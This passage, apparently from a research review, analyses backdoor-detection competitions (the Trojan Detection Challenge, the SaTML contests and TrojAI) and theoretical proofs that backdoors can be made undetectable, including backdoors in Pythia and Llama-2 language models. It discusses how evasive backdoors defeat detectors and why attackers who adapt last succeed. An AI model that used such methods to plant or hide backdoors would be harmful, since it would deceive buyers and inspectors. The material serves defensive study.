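Each team in the evasive track received 200 clean digit classifiers and 200 backdoor specifications, each giving a trigger and a target class. The team had to submit 200 backdoored networks that matched the specifications, with an average attack success rate of at least 97%. This minimum stopped teams from escaping detection with backdoors that barely worked.

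The competition's server then ran three detectors on the submitted networks and on 200 clean ones that the team had not seen. One was MNTD, which the server trained on four-fifths of the team's own networks and tested on the remaining fifth, repeating this until it had tested them all. The other two were fixed rules, one based on the network's accuracy and the other on whether random patterns set off unusual answers. An entry's score was the highest of the three AUROCs, and lower was better, so a team had to defeat all three detectors.

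Standard backdoors scored 94.1%, and the organisers' own evasive ones scored 73.9%. The top three teams lowered the score to 54.2%, 52.6% and 49.3%. MNTD did no better than chance against the winning methods, even when trained on labelled examples of each team's work. Mazeika and colleagues believe no one had completely evaded MNTD under those conditions before.

However, the scoring was flawed because it rewarded teams for pushing a fixed detector's AUROC below 50%. A detector with an AUROC of 30% ranks a backdoored network above a clean one in only 30% of pairs, so reversing the sign of its scores raises its AUROC to 70%. If the three detectors had AUROCs of 30%, 35% and 49% on a team's networks, the official score would be 49%, although a defender who reversed the first detector would reach 70%. The organisers could have prevented this by counting the larger of the AUROC and 100% minus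 the AUROC, which would have made 50% the best possible score.

MNTD is much less prone to this problem because it learns the direction of the difference from the team's own networks. For the fixed detectors, Mazeika and colleagues report that all the winning entries still beat the organisers' evasive backdoors after allowing for reversal. A reversed detector could therefore have achieved at most about 74%. The 49.3% figure may understate how detectable the winning entry was, but the entry was still much harder to detect than a standard backdoor.

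Reversing the detector would also help a real defender less than the arithmetic implies, because the defender would have to know that this attacker had overshot. A fixed detector that scores 94% on standard backdoors scores 6% on them once reversed. A better response is to flag unusual scores in either direction. Suppose clean networks score between 40 and 60 on some test, standard backdoored networks score about 80, and overshooting ones score about 20. Flagging every score outside the clean range catches both kinds of backdoored network, but still misses one that scores 50.

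The ranking of the top teams is also uncertain. With 200 networks of each kind, the AUROC of a detector that guesses at random has a standard deviation of about three percentage points. The best score among three such detectors would average about 52% if their errors were independent. That is almost exactly the second team's score, so the gap between first and second place could easily be luck.

### What the finalists knew

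The rules had promised that the final round would use the winning evasive method, but the organisers used the method of the runner-up, a team called NJUST, whose entry had scored 52.6%. The final round therefore did not test the winning entry, which had scored 49.3%, and comparing that score with the finalists' 100% means comparing two different kinds of backdoor.

The organisers trained 1,000 digit classifiers for the round and gave half of them NJUST's backdoors. Neural Cleanse had an AUROC of 60.3%, MNTD 49.8% and ABS 49.0%. Two teams reached 100%, and a third reached 99.7%. One of the two perfect scores went to Di Tang, who had also won the evasive track.

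The finalists had no labelled examples of NJUST's backdoors. The organisers left out a training set on purpose, to see how existing detectors performed against an unfamiliar method (*Final Round Dataset*, mmazeika, 2022). They expected teams to reuse their first-round detectors "without modification", according to the Trojan Detection Challenge's *Tracks* page. Teams had the networks for just under four days and could submit five sets of predictions. The round followed the format of the earlier test phase, in which the organisers kept scores hidden, so teams could not easily have tuned their detectors by trial and error.

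The winning detectors had learned from labelled examples of other evasive backdoors. The first round's training networks included 250 digit classifiers, half of them with the organisers' evasive backdoors, and the triggers and target classes followed the same pattern as in the final. The detectors then worked on backdoors hidden by a different method. This is better evidence than a high score on familiar backdoors, though the two methods may have left similar traces in the networks.

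Huster and colleagues tested a milder version of this change. They trained 400 small networks on pictures of clothing and gave the backdoored ones one of two types of trigger. A classifier trained on networks with only one type had an AUROC of 83% to 100% on networks with the other, as long as it sorted the weights first. Neither type of backdoor was built to evade detection. The same method had an AUROC of only 52% in a TrojAI round where both the triggers and the networks changed more.

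The rules on the official website, Trojan Detection Challenge (2022), also let the finalists use patterns across the whole set of test networks, for example by sorting them into clusters. If the same method altered half of 1,000 networks, those networks may form a visible group even if nobody knows in advance what the alteration looks like. Most buyers of a model would lack this advantage, because someone who has downloaded a single model has no such group to compare it with. Even a perfect AUROC would not give that person the threshold they need.

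### Who moves last

The teams in the evasive track knew which detectors their backdoors would be tested against, and the finalists built their detectors knowing that evasive backdoors existed. The evasive-track teams had no chance to respond to these new detectors. The scores near 50% and the score of 100% are both valid, but they come from different stages of the contest, which the organisers ended after the defenders' turn.

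All three detectors in the evasive track used only a network's outputs, not its weights, so teams gained nothing by hiding traces in the weights. The strongest new detectors did read the weights. IUB, which shared first place in the final round, trained a deep network directly on them. Mazeika and colleagues take this success as a sign that it may be hard to insert a backdoor without leaving a large mark on the weights, which would help defenders. That may be true, but the competition results support it only for backdoors built to fool other kinds of detector. No one in the competition tested whether an attacker could remove the mark by training against a detector that reads weights.

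Another round of adaptation seems to favour the attacker when detectors judge a network by its outputs. *Game of Trojans* (2024) models the attacker and the detector as players in a game who adapt to each other. It proves that the attacker can end up with a network whose outputs are indistinguishable from a clean one's, and in its experiments such an attacker got past existing detectors. This fits MNTD's collapse in the evasive track, but it doesn't show what would happen with detectors that read weights.

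Outside a competition, whether the attacker or the defender moves last depends on when the buyer inspects the model. At delivery, a supplier who has tested the model against the published detectors has moved last. But a buyer who keeps the model can scan it again later with detectors that did not exist when the attacker made the backdoor. This helps the buyer only if a better detector arrives before someone uses the trigger, and its designers may have no examples of the attacker's method to learn from.

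The networks' small size is another reason for caution. The final round used only five-layer digit classifiers, and TrojAI found that detecting backdoors from weights got harder as networks grew. The 2022 competition left out language models because researchers had not yet explored hard-to-detect backdoors in them.

### The 2023 language-model edition

The 2023 edition used two Pythia language models, with 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. Teams knew that each model contained 1,000 backdoors and had to find the triggers, rather than determine whether a model had a backdoor. The competition no longer had an evasive track. The organisers planted the backdoors and trained the models to resist the standard ways of searching for them.

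A typical trigger was an ordinary-looking sentence, and a typical target was a command that could damage a computer if a program ran it automatically. There were 100 targets with ten triggers each. Teams received all the targets, plus the triggers for 20 of them as training examples (Trojan Detection Challenge, 2023). They could submit 20 guesses for each of the other 80 targets. The organiser Mazeika (2023) announced in *TDC 2023 Update* that the test phase used new models, triggers and targets, so teams could not simply memorise the ones they had practised on.

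The organisers scored the guesses in two ways. The elicitation score measured how closely the model's output matched the target when it received a guessed trigger. Recall measured how closely the guesses matched the triggers that the organisers had planted. For a target with planted triggers *Y* and guesses *X*, it was

recall = (1/|*Y*|) · Σ max similarity(*x*, *y*)

where the sum runs over the planted triggers *y* and the maximum over the guesses *x*. Each planted trigger is compared with its closest guess, and the results are averaged. Similarity depends on how many words and runs of words the two strings share. If one of ten planted triggers had an exact match and the guesses had nothing in common with the other nine, recall would be 10%.

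*Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) reports winning scores for the smaller model of 98.7% for elicitation and 16.7% for recall. Published search methods had scored between 3% and 36% on elicitation, so the teams improved greatly on it. They achieved almost nothing on recall, where sentences drawn at random from text resembling the training triggers would score 14–17% because they share some words with the planted triggers.

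The overall ranking used the average of the two scores. The winner averaged about 58%, and about 49 of those 58 points came from elicitation. A team could therefore finish near the top without identifying any planted triggers. Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar (2024) report in *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition* that no team identified the planted triggers, although their own team won the contest on the smaller model and could produce every target on its own computers.

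The strings that teams found were accidental triggers, which produced the target even though nobody had planted them. Some accidental triggers are variations on a planted one. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes backdoors in language models as fuzzy, because parts of a trigger or garbled versions of it often work too. For example, if the trigger is the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars, the first bar and the first five letters may be enough. This helps defenders, who can find the backdoor without guessing the exact phrase. But fuzziness can't explain most of the 2023 results, because the strings that teams found were no more similar to the planted triggers than random sentences were.

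A more likely explanation is that a powerful search can make a language model produce almost any short text, even if no one trained it to. The competition had a separate track on getting a safety-trained model to misbehave, and Straznickas and colleagues point out that the same search methods worked on both tracks. Finding a string that produces a harmful command is therefore weak evidence of a backdoor. An inspector would need to run the same search on a comparable clean model and see whether the clean model took much more effort.

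Straznickas and colleagues also started the search at planted triggers to check whether small changes could make the target even more likely. Only 5.5% of the planted triggers in the smaller practice-phase model, and about 33% in the test-phase model, were already the best string in their neighbourhood. A search for the string with the strongest effect will therefore move away from most planted triggers, even if it starts there. The team tried several other measures that might have favoured the planted triggers, and none worked.

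The search for a trigger went much faster when it started from a known trigger for a different target, sometimes reaching a working string in one to three steps. The two triggers had no obvious connection, so the training may have linked the backdoors to one another inside the model. A detector might be able to exploit this, but nobody has shown that one can, and the speedup may depend on the model containing 1,000 backdoors.

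The teams failed despite having more help than an inspector could expect. They knew every harmful output, had 200 examples of triggers, and could compare the model with the version from before the tampering. But they had to recover the exact trigger, while an inspector only needs to tell that the model has been corrupted. Straznickas and colleagues think detecting corruption is probably much easier, and the 2023 competition did not test it.

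### The SaTML 2024 competition

A 2024 competition at the SaTML conference gave teams a better chance of finding planted triggers than the 2023 competition had. *Competition Report* (Rando, Croce et al., 2024) describes five copies of Llama-2, a language model with seven billion parameters, that the organisers trained to refuse harmful requests. Each copy had a different backdoor, with a trigger that made the model comply with any request it was added to, whereas each trigger in the 2023 competition produced one fixed text.

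Teams submitted one string of 5 to 15 tokens for each of the five models. The organisers added it to private test questions and used another network, called a reward model, to give safer answers higher ratings. A team's score was the sum of its average ratings on each model, and the lowest score won.

The five models scored 12.0 in total with no string added and −37.7 with the planted triggers. The best of the 12 entries, from a team called TML, scored −33.4, which covers 91% of that gap. Krystof Mitka came second with −29.7 (84%), and the third team covered 65%. The effects of the four weakest entries ranged from almost none to modest.

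Some of these strings were the planted triggers. Mitka recovered one exactly, a phrase about apple juice, and another except for its final exclamation mark. But for the model with the apple-juice trigger, two teams on the leaderboard had strings that worked better than the planted one, with average ratings of −7.1 and −6.0 against its −5.2. The more effective of the two, from TML, shared no tokens with the planted trigger.

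In another model, by contrast, the planted trigger was far stronger than any string the teams found. It lowered the average rating to −12.0, while the best string found reached only −7.0 and looked nothing like the trigger. A defender who found that string would have good reason to think the search had succeeded, even though the planted trigger remained in the model. In a test on practice questions, even five random strings lowered this model's average rating from 2.8 to −0.5. The strength of a string's effect therefore did not reliably show whether someone had planted it.

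Both of the top teams narrowed the search by comparing the five models. All five started from the same original model, so the tokens in one model's trigger tended to have internal representations unusually different from those in the other four. For four of the models, TML used this to cut about 32,000 possible tokens to between 33 and 62. Mitka also benefited from the organisers' hints and from some triggers being readable English. For the trigger with the exclamation mark, the comparison picked out only four fragments, and Mitka guessed the rest of the phrase.

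Rando and colleagues acknowledge that a defender is unlikely to have several copies of a model with different backdoors. They tampered with 25% of the safety-training data to make sure the backdoors were strong, although earlier work had found that 5% was enough. Weaker backdoors might leave smaller differences between models. As in 2023, every model in the competition had a backdoor, so the results provide no false positive rate, which is how often the same methods would produce a convincing "trigger" from a clean model.

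Later contests have used larger models and less familiar backdoors. The trading firm Jane Street planted backdoors in three copies of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, and invited the public to find the triggers. According to zxsimon's *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, training them apparently took 20,000 GPU-hours. Another participant, who wrote *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs*, failed with an approach based on prompts and activations, then solved some of the models using direct access to their internals.

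SaTML's 2026 competition, the Anti-BAD Challenge, asked teams to remove backdoors instead of finding the triggers, so they didn't have to tell planted triggers from accidental ones. The organisers planted the backdoor in each model using a different, undisclosed method, according to the challenge's *Call for Participation*. The winner scored 91% on a measure that combines how well the backdoor was removed with how useful the model remained (Anti-BAD Challenge, 2026). Its lowest task score was 76%, on a multilingual task. The backdoors were already in place when the teams began work, so the attackers again had no chance to adapt to the defences.

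## What did the TrojAI programme learn from years of testing detectors?

The contests described so far each lasted a few months, whereas TrojAI tested backdoor detectors from June 2020 until late 2024, with new models and new backdoors in each round. Research teams built many detectors that worked well on the kind of model the teams had practised on, but these detectors often did much worse when the task, the trigger or the training settings changed, even though nobody had chosen those changes to defeat them.

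### The programme

IARPA asked for proposals for TrojAI in May 2019, and the research began in 2020. The goal, according to IARPA's *TrojAI* page, was software that could find backdoors in a finished AI system before anyone deployed it. In one of the page's examples, a network tells soldiers from civilians by their clothing, but an attacker has trained it to classify anyone wearing a military patch as a civilian.

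IARPA paid four groups, led by ARM, the International Computer Science Institute, Peraton and SRI International, to build detectors. Four other organisations did the testing. One of them, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American government's measurement agency, ran the detectors on its own machines.

The rounds listed in NIST's *TrojAI Test and Evaluation Documentation* start with image classifiers and move through language tasks, object detection and malware to large language models. For these rounds, the testers trained 19,264 models and put backdoors in about half of them. Figures from Reese and colleagues give these totals:

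| Type of model | Datasets | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller language models | 6 | 6,882 |
| Image classifiers | 6 | 6,790 |
| Cybersecurity models | 6 | 2,568 |
| Agents in simulated worlds | 4 | 1,912 |
| Object detectors | 2 | 918 |
| Large language models | 3 | 194 |

Large language models made up 1% of the total. The smallest models had a few layers, and the largest had nine billion parameters.

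The testers also gave teams fewer models to practise on over time. Teams received 1,000 labelled models in June 2020, 11 in a language-model round in October 2024, and only one clean and one backdoored example in some late rounds. This was closer to a real buyer's position, since a buyer is unlikely to have hundreds of backdoored models of the right design.

In 2022, IARPA extended the programme to cover removing backdoors, because throwing away an expensive model is often impractical. Removal also proved difficult. In one set of language-model results that Reese and colleagues reproduce, the best entry left the triggers working 66% of the time. Another entry reduced this to about 41%, but its models scored only 25% on a multiple-choice knowledge test, the same as guessing.

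### Testing on hidden models

NIST split most detection datasets into training, test and holdout models. It published the training models and kept the others hidden on its own machines. Each team submitted its detector as a container, a file holding a program and all the software it needs. NIST ran the container on the hidden models and posted the scores on a public leaderboard. *Trojan Detection Evaluation* (Majurski, Juba and colleagues, 2020) described this arrangement in the programme's first year.

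NIST ran the teams' detectors itself instead of sending out the test models, because a researcher with the models could have examined them by hand, and the programme wanted detectors that worked automatically. Sending the models would have been easier, since research software tends to break when the people who wrote it aren't there to fix it. Because NIST was running other people's code on government computers, it ran each container in a separate virtual machine with no internet connection. For official results, the software also had to be able to retrain itself on a new collection of models, so that it would still be useful after the round.

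Teams can still learn about hidden test models by submitting several versions of a detector, keeping whichever scores best and repeating. This gradually fits the detector to the test set. NIST limited this by accepting a submission only about every 12 hours. It also ran detectors on the holdout models, which did not count towards the leaderboard. A detector that did much better on the test models than on the holdout models had probably benefited from this trial and error.

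NIST warned that leaderboard scores applied only to the dataset in question and did not measure a detector's general quality.

### Why the programme turned to AUROC

The early rounds scored detectors by cross-entropy, which measures how much probability a detector gives to the right answer. If a detector gives a model probability *p* of having a backdoor, its loss is

−ln *p* if the model has one, and −ln(1 − *p*) if it does not

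and the score is the average loss over all the models. Lower is better. A detector that always answers 50% scores about 0.69. The pass mark was 0.345, half of that, which a detector could reach by giving the right answer a probability of 71% every time.

Cross-entropy loss is much higher for confident mistakes. Giving a clean model a 99.9% probability of having a backdoor produces a loss of 6.9, while giving it 90% produces a loss of 2.3, although a buyer would reject the model in both cases. In a test of 100 models, the first mistake alone would add a fifth of the average loss allowed for a pass. Teams soon learned to avoid extreme probabilities.

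Reese and colleagues found that some of the apparent progress came from adjustments of this kind. In the September 2022 round, one team cut its loss from 0.35 to 0.26 while its AUROC rose only from 95.9% to 96.6%. In a round on PDF malware detectors, another team submitted a detector that output only two values, 0 and 0.92. It had the lowest loss of the round, 0.147, with an AUROC of 95.8%. Another submission from the same team separated clean and backdoored models better than any other in the round, with an AUROC of 99.2%, but had a loss of 0.244.

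The round had 120 test models. Assuming half had backdoors, the two-answer detector's scores are what one would expect if it caught all 60 of those and wrongly flagged 5 of the 60 clean ones. That would be a false positive rate of about 8%, which isn't obvious from the loss or the AUROC.

The programme eventually made AUROC, which depends only on how well a detector ranks the models, its main measure. This was sensible for comparing methods, but it removed the reward for trustworthy probabilities, which someone needs when deciding whether to use a single downloaded model.

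### Fitting the round

The testers looked for overfitting in the February 2021 image round by comparing each detector's scores on the training models and on the hidden test and holdout models. Early submissions from a team that included Purdue and Rutgers universities did very well on the training models and poorly on both hidden sets. The team's next submission did worse on the training models but better on the hidden ones, and it passed the round.

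Reese and colleagues plot results for three teams, none of which did much better on the test models than on the holdout models. The teams had fitted their detectors to the examples they could see, but apparently not to the hidden test set. This suggests that the limits on submissions worked, at least in that round.

The testers also ran detectors from each of three image rounds on models from the other two. All three rounds used artificial traffic signs on road backgrounds, so the basic task was the same. One team built detectors for the December 2020 models that did well on those models but poorly on the ones from August 2020 and February 2021. The Purdue and Rutgers team's detectors became better at handling models from other rounds. Some of those it submitted in February 2021 also did well on the August models and reasonably well on the December ones.

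Adapting a detector to a different kind of model was harder still. A detector for image classifiers could not run unchanged on a language model, and teams had to do a lot of new work even when the underlying idea still applied.

### Sensitivity to training settings

The testers then asked which properties of a model made detectors misclassify it. They selected detectors that had done well, usually with an AUROC of at least 85%. For each detector, they trained a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions, to predict from a model's properties whether the detector would classify it correctly. They estimated how much each property contributed to the tree's predictions.

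Training settings often had a large effect on detectors' accuracy. In the August 2022 object-detection round, the selected detectors correctly classified 85% of the models trained with higher learning rates, which change the weights more at each training step, and 68% of those trained with the lowest. They correctly classified 94% of the models trained for fewer than four passes through the data, compared with 75% of the rest.

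The direction of these effects sometimes changed between rounds. In the September 2022 image round, models trained with higher learning rates were slightly harder to judge, not easier. Less accurate models were harder to judge in February 2021, but more accurate ones were harder in September 2022. A buyer therefore can't use these results as a general guide to which models a detector will get wrong.

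A network's design usually made little difference to detectors' accuracy, but there were exceptions. In September 2022, one team's detectors correctly classified 95% of the networks of one standard design and 67% of those of another. The type of trigger could matter even more. In a language round in January 2022, detectors correctly classified only 32% of the models with one kind of trigger phrase, compared with 86% of all other models.

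Some of these patterns may be accidental. The testers had not varied one setting at a time, and a setting such as the number of training passes can reflect how difficult the task was. For the February 2021 round, Reese and colleagues estimate that the settings they studied allowed about 900 million combinations, and their data covered around 300. Covering more was slow because even a simple image model took 5 to 10 hours to train on a powerful graphics card.

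A detector's settings could also change its result. The testers retrained one of the best object-detection entries, which had an AUROC of 98.7%, with 128 values of one setting, all within the range its makers had suggested. It gave the wrong answer about 10% of the time. Right and wrong answers came from overlapping ranges of the setting, so no range was clearly safe to recommend.

### Larger models

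Detectors that analyse a model's weights became less competitive as models grew during the programme. Reese and colleagues describe trigger inversion as arguably the most successful approach in the competitive rounds, particularly the later ones with larger models, although it needed far more computing.

Every detector that the testers plotted for the October 2024 language-model detection round had an AUROC below 60%. Their cross-entropy was above 1.0, which is worse than they would have scored by giving every model a 50% chance of having a backdoor. They did this poorly even though weight analysis should have been somewhat easier in the language-model rounds. The testers made those models by fine-tuning published ones, because training from scratch would have cost too much, and an inspector can compare a fine-tuned model with its original.

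This seems to conflict with the perfect AUROCs that BAIT and the memorisation score achieved in a TrojAI language-model round. Those scores presumably come from the April 2024 round, which had only 12 test models, compared with 136 in October. If half of the 12 were clean, a detector that wrongly flags 30% of clean models would have about a 12% chance of flagging none of them. The April result is encouraging but cannot establish a low false positive rate.

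### Combining detectors

Combining detectors should help if they make different mistakes. If three detectors are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote will be right about 90% of the time. If all three make the same errors, the vote will be right only 80% of the time.

The testers combined the best detectors from the first nine rounds in two ways. One was a weighted sum that could drop unhelpful detectors (penalised regression), and the other was a more flexible method called a support vector machine. On the test models, one of the combinations beat the best single detector in every round. But the testers appear to have fitted the combinations to those same results, so the holdout models are the fairer trial. Reese and colleagues report these cross-entropy losses on them:

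| Round | Best single detector | Penalised regression | Support vector machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images, June 2020 | 0.225 | 0.221 | 0.258 |
| Images, August 2020 | 0.383 | 0.716 | 0.414 |
| Images, December 2020 | 0.293 | 0.171 | 0.232 |
| Images, February 2021 | 0.318 | 0.247 | 0.259 |
| Sentiment, March 2021 | 0.241 | 0.152 | 0.179 |
| Sentiment, April 2021 | 0.296 | 0.343 | 0.337 |
| Names in text, May 2021 | 0.322 | 0.221 | 0.188 |
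| Question answering, September 2021 | 0.399 | 0.483 | 0.701 |
| Mixed language tasks, January 2022 | 0.391 | 0.487 | 0.605 |

A combination of detectors beat the best single detector in five of the nine rounds, sometimes by a wide margin, and did worse in the other four. Twice, a combination did worse than answering 50% every time. The best single detector's loss changed by an average of 14% between the test and holdout models, compared with 51% for combinations using penalised regression and 60% for those using a support vector machine. The testers concluded that single detectors were currently more reliable.

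One likely reason is that the detectors were too similar. The correlation between pairs of detectors averaged 0.68 to 0.87, depending on the round and dataset, and some pairs gave almost identical results. Many were successive submissions from the same team.

A second study combined detectors' outputs using random forests, which average the answers of many decision trees, and found that combining detectors from several teams worked better than combining detectors from one team. In the December 2020 round, 17 detectors from three teams were good enough to include, but accuracy on the data used for fitting stopped improving once seven or eight were combined. Adding a detector that looks for a different kind of trace can help more than adding another version of the same detector, which contributes little.

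### Natural trojans

Detectors also flagged models that nobody had tampered with. A network that has mostly seen cows standing on grass may learn to recognise cows partly by the grass, so adding grass to another picture could push it towards answering "cow". Reese and colleagues call such weaknesses natural trojans. The antler patterns that ABS recovered from clean networks seem to be of this kind.

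Trigger inversion has particular difficulty telling natural trojans from planted ones, because both let a small change to the input have a large effect. The testers tried to make the distinction clearer by using only accurate models and by training many of them to resist adversarial examples. This training may itself have caused some false alarms, since false alarms on clean models sometimes increased with the amount of it. Teams also added filters to remove false alarms.

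Reese and colleagues write that the programme overcame the problem with statistical methods and with patches that tested for natural weaknesses. But they also describe false positives as a persistent challenge and list reliably separating natural trojans from planted ones as future work, which suggests that the programme reduced the problem rather than solved it.

An alarm set off by a natural trojan is false if the buyer wants to know whether the supplier sabotaged the model. But it may be correct if the buyer is asking whether someone could make the model fail with a simple pattern, because an attacker who discovers a natural trojan can use it too.

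A far larger share of alarms would also be false outside the programme, where fewer than half of models are likely to have backdoors. Suppose one model in 1,000 has a backdoor, and a detector catches 90% of backdoored models with a false positive rate of 5%. Scanning 1,000 models would produce about 50 false alarms and probably one correct detection. The detector might still help a buyer choose which models to examine more closely, but the buyer could not reject every model it flagged.

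### What TrojAI left untested

Reese and colleagues acknowledge that many early rounds used simple attacks and that they did only limited work on advanced ones. They describe their work on sophisticated backdoors in language models as introductory. The programme did not cover speech models, reasoning models or agents built on language models, and it barely went beyond models with seven billion parameters. The DeepSeek model in Jane Street's contest is about 75 times the size of TrojAI's largest. The programme's work on the internals of backdoored language models, including some promising tests of linear probes, also began late.

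Reese told SIGNAL Media that the programme's teams had produced slightly more than 150 publications, and that outside researchers, including some at the Alan Turing Institute, were using its datasets.

The most important limit of TrojAI's results, for adversaries that adapt, is that the backdoors never changed in response to the detectors. In each round, the testers finished the backdoored models first, and the teams then adjusted their detectors for weeks or months. The testers made later rounds harder with new tasks, new triggers and fewer examples, but they did so to learn what makes detection difficult, not to defeat a particular detector. TrojAI's scores therefore show how detectors handle unfamiliar backdoors, and probably overstate how well they would do against a supplier who had tested a model against those detectors.

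The sensitivity results give some idea of how much they might overstate it. Accuracy fell by 10 to 50 percentage points when training or triggers differed, even though the testers had not chosen those differences to defeat any detector. In TrojAI's threat model, the supplier controls both training and triggers. Changes that hurt one detector did not always hurt another, so a supplier trying to evade detection would have to test the model against each detector.

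NIST's precautions would not prevent this. Hidden models and 12-hour waits stopped teams from fitting their detectors to the test, but they do not restrict a supplier who has a copy of the detector. The programme did not measure how well its detectors would work against such a supplier. In discussing backdoor removal, Reese and colleagues write that adaptive attacks easily break defences based on rules of thumb, and call for methods with provable guarantees.

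## Can any detector be guaranteed to find a hidden backdoor?

No detector can be guaranteed to find every backdoor. Cryptographers have proved, under widely held assumptions, that in some kinds of network a supplier can plant backdoors that no practical test will reveal, even one that reads every weight. Another theorem shows that a detector that must work against every possible adversary may do no better than guessing. But these proofs apply to narrower situations than their conclusions suggest, and a defender does better if they can inspect the triggered input or control some of the training.

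### What it means for a backdoor to be undetectable

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) defines undetectability by comparing the honest training algorithm that a customer asked for with the attacker's algorithm, which produces a model and a secret key. Anyone with the key can flip the model's answer to any input by changing the input slightly. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can tell which algorithm produced a model. This definition covers every efficient detector, whereas a competition counts a backdoor as hard to detect if particular detectors miss it, even though another detector might find it.

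A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as the square or the cube. This excludes trying every possible input. The test's advantage is

|Pr(flags a backdoored model) − Pr(flags an honest model)|

which is the gap between its true and false positive rates. A detector that flags 60% of backdoored models and 20% of honest ones has an advantage of 40 percentage points. For an undetectable backdoor, every efficient test's advantage must shrink faster than 1/*n*, 1/*n*², 1/*n*³ and so on as the problem size *n* grows. The AUROC of any efficient detector then approaches 50%. Because the definition is about growth, it does not settle what a test could achieve on a network of one particular size.

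### Query access and full access

A detector with query access can run the model on inputs of its choice but cannot look inside it. Goldwasser and colleagues assume only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse, which most modern cryptography depends on. They show that every training procedure then has a backdoored version that no efficient test can distinguish from the original by queries. Without the backdoor's key, no efficient search can find even one input on which the tampered model and the original disagree.

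That last part holds even for a searcher who has the weights, so no efficient form of trigger inversion can find the planted trigger in every model. The weights might still reveal the backdoor, because the theorem does not guarantee that the tampered network internally resembles an honestly trained one.

With full access, the detector gets the architecture, the weights and the training data. Here the 2022 theorems cover only networks with one hidden layer, whose incoming weights are random numbers that training leaves alone. They need stronger assumptions, which depend on the network:

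- For networks that apply cosine functions to random combinations of the input (random Fourier features), the assumption is that certain lattice problems are hard even for quantum computers. A lattice is a regular grid of points in many dimensions, and the problems involve finding its shortest steps.
- For networks of ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero, the assumption is that sparse PCA is hard. This is the problem of finding a few related variables in a mass of noise. Its hardness rests on that of planted clique, the problem of finding a group of mutual friends hidden in a large random network.

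In both cases, no efficient test can distinguish the backdoored network from an honestly trained one. The attacker runs the agreed training algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers.

The full-access theorems don't apply to pretrained models such as modern language models, because their weights don't come from a known random distribution (*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, 2026). The lattice-based backdoor also gives the attacker little advantage, because someone without the key can efficiently find adversarial examples at least as strong as those the key provides (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, 2026).

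Bogdanov and colleagues prove a result that is stronger in both respects. Their backdoor is statistically undetectable, meaning even a test with unlimited computing power has only a small advantage. It works in networks with many layers, as long as the first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses the input and the later layers roughly preserve distances. If the first layer turns *n* numbers into *m*, a test's advantage is at most about √(*m*/*n*), ignoring smaller factors. For example, if the layer compresses a million numbers into 100, the limit is about 1%.

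Unlimited computing power doesn't help a detector. The backdoor provides pairs of different inputs to which the network gives almost the same output. An exhaustive search would find these pairs, but honest networks of this kind contain them too. The attacker's only advantage is knowing where to find them. Under standard lattice assumptions, nobody else can find such a pair efficiently.

Bogdanov and colleagues describe two other results that extend full-access undetectability. The first, from 2024, covers some language models but relies on obfuscation, a way of scrambling programs that remains far from practical. Even the honest models in that result must contain scrambled programs. The second, from 2026, covers pretrained image classifiers and relies on sparse PCA.

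### No detector works against every adversary

Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, reach a negative result without any cryptography. They define detection as a game:

1. Someone collects *N* training examples from a clean source.
2. A coin toss decides whether an attacker replaces a share of them with examples from another source.
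3. A standard algorithm trains a model on the result.
4. The detector receives the model and some extra clean examples, and guesses how the coin landed.

The detector's error is the average of its false positive rate and its miss rate, so random guessing gives 50%. A universal detector must keep its error below some limit for every allowed pair of clean and backdoored sources. Pichler and colleagues make the detector's task easier by allowing only pairs that overlap very little. For the impossibility proof, they also give the detector the training examples themselves and an exact description of the clean source.

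Suppose there are a million possible training pictures, all equally likely in clean data. The attacker secretly picks 100,000 of them and draws every training example from that set. The detector is given 100 training examples and a full description of the clean source, but not the attacker's set, so the only evidence of a backdoor is a repeated picture. The chance of a repeat is about 0.5% in clean data and 5% in backdoored data. A detector that raises an alarm at every repeat would be wrong about 48% of the time.

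No cleverer rule would help much. With *M* pictures in the attacker's set, the proof gives a minimum error of

½ · exp(−*N*² / (*M* − *N*))

Here *N*² is 10,000 and *M* − *N* is 99,900, so the exponent is about −0.1 and the minimum error is 45%. With 300 examples, the minimum error falls to 20% because repeats become more common. A detector that knew the attacker's set would almost never be wrong, even with 100 examples, because the chance that 100 clean pictures would all fall in that set is 1 in 10¹⁰⁰.

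With infinitely many possible examples, the minimum error is 50%. This is the no-free-lunch theorem: for any detector, there is some clean source and some adversary against which it does no better than a coin toss. With finitely many, the detector needs a minimum amount of training data, which grows roughly with the square root of the number of possible examples. Pichler and colleagues calculate this minimum for a maximum error of 10% and sources that overlap by at most 0.1%:

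| Dataset | Possible examples | Training examples needed, at least |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) | 10⁷³⁹⁸ | 10³⁶⁹⁷ |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 10¹⁸⁸⁸ | 10⁹⁴² |
| Adult (census records) | 10²² | 10⁹ |
| Heart Disease (patient records) | 3 × 10¹³ | 10⁵ |
| Iris (flower measurements) | 2 million | 10 |

Only Iris, with 150 flowers, has enough examples to meet the minimum. Meeting the minimum doesn't guarantee success, but Pichler and colleagues prove that detection is possible when the number of possible examples is small enough. Suppose there are ten possible examples, the attacker replaces a tenth of the training data, and the two sources overlap by at most 10%. Their formula then guarantees that a detector that sees the data and knows the clean source will have an error below 10% with about 33,000 training examples.

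The enormous numbers in the table overstate the problem in practice. They apply when the clean data can come from any source, including one that produces pictures of random dots, but real photographs are a tiny fraction of possible pictures. The game also counts any replaced data as a backdoor, whether or not the trained model misbehaves. Pichler and colleagues give a small example in which the model does misbehave. The attacker knew the detector's method and replaced about half of 150 training examples. This changed the classifier's decisions, but the detector's statistical test found nothing unusual (*p* = 0.24).

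They conclude that a detector must make assumptions about its adversary or its data, and that detection can still work in specific situations. The 100% detection scores in the 2022 competition are consistent with this, because those detectors faced one method on one kind of network.

### A defender who sees the trigger

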